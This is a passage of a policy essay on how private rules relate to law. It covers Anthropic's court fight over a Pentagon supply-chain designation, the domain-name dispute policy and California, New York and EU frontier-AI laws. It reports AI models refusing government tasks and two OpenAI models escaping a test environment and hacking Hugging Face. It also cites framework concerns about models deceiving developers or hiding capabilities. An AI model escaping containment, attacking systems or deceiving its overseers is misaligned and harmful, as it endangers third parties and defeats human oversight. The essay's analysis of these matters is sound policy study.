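The other designation was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

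Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), over a dissent by Judge Karen Henderson. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use, and it does not mention an adversary.

The majority gave these verbs their plain dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To "manipulate" something is to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" something is to decline to allow it, so a supplier can do both without bad intentions. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but it gives page references for the majority's reasoning.

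Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The argument over the military operation had then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

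The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation, and that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards were sufficient.

Henderson thought the act was about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

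The best argument for the majority's result is that a commander needs to know whether a tool will work, but this concern does not clearly single out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in that respect than other models. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause also would not have changed Claude's training. Unless Anthropic retrained the model as well, it would have been just as likely to refuse an order in battle under the new contract.

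The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank whose senior fellow filed the only outside brief for the government, puts more weight on democratic accountability. It argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can hold the president, but not a supplier, responsible for a war. This is a serious objection to letting labs set the limits of military force, but it is a better reason to find another supplier than to call the first one a security risk.

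### What the courts left open

The two statutes are worded differently, so each court could be right about what its statute covers. Their constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile, because the courts disagree about why the government acted.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, and appeals courts grant few such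 requests. For now the department can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, while Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

Even a complete victory would not give Anthropic what it wanted from the negotiations. Neither ruling makes a usage policy binding on a government that rejects it. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the D.C. Circuit accepted Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as a reason to exclude it. If Lin's view prevails, Anthropic can compete for federal work without being blacklisted for criticising the government, but the department can still buy from someone else.

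The courts also did not have to decide whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the two clauses. That question may matter more to the labs than the designation does. A lab that can refuse to sell can at least keep its own model out of uses it considers dangerous, but its usage policy gives it no protection if the government can compel the sale.

### What rival labs accepted

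Hegseth had ordered in January that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. In the February meeting, he told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. By then, xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work.

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The company said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the published wording allowed "all lawful purposes" and defined the weapons limit largely by existing law and department policy. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language about surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, which would give it more technical control than Anthropic had.

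In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic, and outsiders cannot see how OpenAI's safeguards work on classified systems. But the deals differ in an important way on paper, because a limit defined by existing law adds little if the law permits too much, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance.

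The department could do without Anthropic because it had these alternatives. If the leading labs had all insisted on the same two clauses, the department would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel the labs. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity.

### Why ICANN never faced this test

The UDRP has outlasted several American administrations, but it was never used to stop the US government from doing something it wanted to do. The government had asked for such a policy in its 1998 White Paper. Until October 2016, ICANN also depended on a contract with the Commerce Department for its role in running the root of the domain-name system. The policy constrains people who register names, and it helped the government by keeping trademark disputes from disrupting a growing industry.

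ICANN came closest to defying governments when it approved .xxx, the pornography domain, despite their objections. It was able to disagree with Washington because the Commerce Department, which still had to authorise changes to the root, let this one through.

The UDRP's long survival therefore shows that a private rule can last when a powerful government finds it useful, but it offers almost no evidence about whether a private rule can last when that government wants to remove it.

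### Did the restrictions achieve anything?

On a pessimistic reading, private limits fail against states. Anthropic lost the business and the department found other suppliers, so the two clauses don't restrict military users of rival models. Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. Few smaller companies could take that risk.

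The dispute is nevertheless the best evidence so far that a lab will keep a usage rule when doing so is costly. But on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its safety framework. Keeping the military clauses endangered its sales to one customer and that customer's contractors, whereas a pause could have put it behind its rivals in every market. A lab's firmness about one kind of rule is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat another.

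A more hopeful reading is that the clauses started a public argument that no statute had. When Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, she opened the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* by noting that the case touched on "an important public debate". Former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians filed briefs. The department had to say publicly that it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, and critics can quote that statement if the department's conduct changes. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the new terms, the public might never have learned that the limits existed.

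This second reading is persuasive about what happened in 2026, but a public argument restrains the military only if it leads to a binding rule, and a spokesman's assurance is not binding. Having the argument in public also took a company willing to be punished. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the September decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If that decision stands, the next lab with a similar objection will have good reason to give in privately.

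## Private rules beside and inside legislation

Private rules can remain in use after legislators act, as the UDRP has. ICANN approved the policy's final text in October 1999. On 29 November, before any UDRP panel had decided a case, President Clinton signed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act (ACPA), a federal law against much the same conduct. Twenty-seven years later trademark owners can still use either the policy or the law, and most choose the private procedure.

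### What Congress added

The ACPA lets a trademark owner sue anyone who registers, sells or uses a confusingly similar domain name with a bad-faith intent to profit from the trademark. Bad faith in any one of these is enough, so the act can apply to someone who registers a name honestly and misuses it later, like the web designer described earlier. In *DSPT International v. Nahum* (2010), a salesman had registered eq-italy.com for the clothing company he worked for. After leaving, he refused to give it back until the company paid commissions he said it owed him. A jury awarded the company $152,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. A UDRP panel would probably have let him keep the name because he had registered it honestly.

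A trademark owner who wins can claim either its actual losses or a court-set amount between $1,000 and $100,000 per name. In 2000 a court ordered John Zuccarini, who registered misspellings of famous names in bulk, to pay the video-game retailer Electronics Boutique $500,000 over five names. Collecting such awards can be hard. Office Depot won about $105,000 from Zuccarini the same year, and in 2010 a company that had taken over the debt was still trying in court to seize his other domain names to pay it.

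If a trademark owner cannot find the domain's holder or bring the holder before an American court, the ACPA lets the owner sue the domain name itself where its registry or registrar is based. The owner can then win only a transfer or cancellation, remedies available through the UDRP for much less money.

Domain holders also gained the right to sue to get back a name lost under a registrar's dispute policy, which the American court recognised in *Sallen*. A trademark owner who knowingly misrepresents the facts to have a name taken away can owe the holder damages and legal fees, whereas a UDRP panel can only declare the complaint abusive.

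The ACPA also generally protects registrars from damages when they cancel or transfer a name under "a reasonable policy" against cybersquatting. Without that clause, a losing holder might have sued the registrar over a transfer, as domain holders had sued Network Solutions in 1996. Congress neither defined "reasonable" nor mentioned ICANN, so ICANN can amend the UDRP without waiting for Congress to amend the law.

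Most complainants want the domain name and do not expect money from an anonymous squatter, so they have little reason to pay for a lawsuit. The ACPA is more useful to owners who have found a defendant worth suing, or whose cases do not meet the UDRP's narrow test.

### Four relations between law and private rules

A legislature that takes up a subject already covered by private rules can do at least four things with them:

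- Replacement: a public body takes over the decision, and the private rule stops mattering.
- Coexistence: the law and the private rule both apply, and the injured person chooses between them, as trademark owners do.
- Shelter from liability: the law protects a company that follows a suitable private rule, as the ACPA protects registrars.
- Incorporation: the law makes a company's own rule binding, so that the company can be punished for breaking it.

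One law can combine several of these approaches, as the ACPA does with coexistence and shelter. The choice of approach also affects what companies put in their rules. A company that wants shelter has a reason to write a rule good enough to qualify, provided that someone else judges whether it does. Under incorporation, each firm promise adds something the company can be fined for breaking.

### California makes the labs' frameworks binding

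California chose to write private rules into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a very large model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve, for example, weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

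The framework must address subjects including capability thresholds, protections, the security of model weights and the dangers of models that the developer uses only internally. The developer decides what the thresholds and protections are, and must then follow what it has written. An analysis by the California Legislature puts the penalty for not doing so at up to $1 million per violation, and another of its analyses shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is only about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, although several violations could add up.

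California only has to show that the developer did not follow its framework, while the FTC in a deception case must also show that the broken promise mattered to customers.

The developer can still rewrite the framework, but according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, it must publish any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days. A lab could therefore weaken a requirement, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its reason three weeks later without breaking this rule.

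Supporters of leaving the standard to the labs argue that legislators cannot keep up with the technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for that reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, warns that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Few people know this field well, so the same people tend to advise governments, work for them and work for the labs.

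Verification is the weaker half of that approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to check whether developers comply. The attorney general, the only one who can sue for the penalties, has to rely on news reports, suspicion and employee tips.

SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who wants the act's protection would be safer going to the state than to an evaluator such as METR. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information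 with independent evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

### The first alleged breach

The first public allegation that a lab had broken its own framework under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the act took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of doing so with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that risk level, such as the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

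OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had explained that it required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it explained the rule in the same report where it applied it to its own product, so nobody outside the company could have relied on that reading beforehand.

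California does not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone else under SB 53. If it brings a case like this one, a judge will have to decide how to read an unclear private rule that has become legally binding. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but when a penalty is at stake they also tend to interpret ambiguity in the defendant's favor. If they favor the defendant in these cases, labs will benefit from writing unclear frameworks.

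SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from misstating its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it complied, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

### A hack that the act did not cover

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. No disclosure rule applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's AI law, SB 53, does require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. But before passing the act, legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, so a loss of control over a model generally counts only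 if it kills or injures someone.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considers the omission a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the extension might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Most start-ups would be exempt if California keeps the $500 million threshold, but the extension would burden OpenAI's larger rivals.

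The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is using other powers in a formal investigation of the hack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said that developers are legally responsible for keeping their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing, but he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of incidents in which its models misbehaved.

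In December Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill that would go further by setting "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. If the state set those limits itself, its judgment about how fast to proceed would replace the labs' own.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet. Davis Polk, a law firm, explains that the act will require large developers to publish frameworks and adhere to them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with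 California*.

New York gave an agency more power over the rules than California did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad authority for the state's Department of Financial Services to make and enforce rules. If labs publish frameworks too vague to break, the department may be able to require more detail without a new statute. California's technology department can recommend updates to definitions, such as who counts as a large developer, but the legislature has to adopt them.

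The European Union combines shelter with some incorporation. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can do this. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about a thousand participants, including the labs, and the European Commission endorsed it.

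Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, while those that don't must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code gives labs weaker legal protection than American registrars have, because following it does not protect a lab from a lawsuit by someone its model has harmed.

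The code also requires each signatory to write its own safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. Each lab sets the limits for acceptable risk but must justify them, and the framework must cover four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These requirements make an empty framework harder to defend than under SB 53.

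| Law | Who writes the standard | Who may change it | Maximum penalty | Charges by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer, covering subjects the act lists | The developer, with published reasons | $1 million per violation | None made public |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer, subject to state rules | The developer; the financial regulator can add rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None possible before 2027 |
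| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Independent experts wrote the code; each signatory writes a framework under it | The AI Office can organise an update of the code; signatories can revise their frameworks | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine announced |

Of these penalties, only the European one is large enough to matter much to a leading lab. The Commission could not impose it until 2 August 2026, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about how strict the Commission will be.

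*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that regulation should centre on published safety frameworks, and also lists an Illinois law and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Relying on these frameworks is the easiest approach politically, because the leading labs already had them. It also means that much of the new law depends on the quality of documents the labs write about themselves.

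### Proposals to override the states

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and several proposals in Congress would override state rules. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. The institute wanted narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

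In July the two sponsored a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Representative Scott Franklin and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's auditing provisions and its narrower override of state law. The bill would replace some state laws but still require developers to have risk-management frameworks, the private documents on which those laws depend.

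A Senate draft reported in September would intervene more directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block dangerous models and an override of state laws. Under such a law, the government could block a model even if the lab had fully followed its own framework.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. If Congress overrode the states without setting its own standards, SB 53's penalties would no longer apply and the labs' frameworks would again be mostly voluntary, even if their text stayed the same.

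The labs may also draft the federal rules. The accord they signed with President Trump in September says, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as Rugaber and colleagues report. According to Duball, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the preliminary version. Companies often know best which precautions are practical. But if Congress enacted the accord largely unchanged, the companies would have chosen which duties to accept, and an independent audit would check only controls they had designed.

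### Whether labs will promise less

Some early privacy policies became vague once the FTC began holding companies to them. SB 53 gives AI labs a similar incentive to be vague. A lab could promise to delay any model that helps a novice complete a specified weapons test, or it could promise to "take appropriate steps" if it considers the risk unacceptable. The attorney general could prove a breach of the first promise from the test results and the release date, but the second would be very hard to break.

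The subjects that the act requires labs to cover limit this only slightly. A lab has to discuss its thresholds, but it can define them so loosely that its staff can always decide that a model has not crossed them.

There is still little evidence that labs are responding this way. The most suggestive example is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said that this document would serve as its framework under the act, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the legal requirements. This separated the commitments Anthropic intended the state to enforce from those it only hoped to meet.

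This separation is reasonable in that it lets a lab try ambitious measures in public without being fined if they prove unworkable. But it also keeps the most ambitious promises out of the document the state is supposed to enforce. SB 53 still prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could apply to a voluntary policy that a lab secretly ignored.

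Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is poor evidence that the act caused this. The promise was in the voluntary policy, and none of Anthropic's three stated reasons for dropping it concerned liability. Later revisions also strengthened parts of that policy. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project is somewhat better evidence of a different problem, which is that a lab can narrow a promise by reinterpreting it without changing the text. The lab may then not think it has made a change that it needs to announce.

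SB 53 probably does the most good at careless labs that had promised little, because they must now publish a framework for the first time or explain to the attorney general why they haven't. It may also lead careful labs to word their commitments more cautiously, so whether it helps overall depends on which kind of lab is more likely to cause a disaster. A fair test would count the specific thresholds and firm deadlines in frameworks from before and after the act, using developers below the $500 million revenue threshold as a comparison group. So few companies build frontier models that even this test might not settle the question.

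Legislators could reduce the incentive by setting a minimum for the most important promises, as New York's regulator may be able to do. They could also hold each model, until its release, to the framework in force when its training began, and allow a later version only if it was stricter. The FTC took a similar approach to Gateway Learning's privacy policy. A lab could still promise less for its next model, but it would have to do so before it knew how dangerous that model was or how much money it would lose by waiting.
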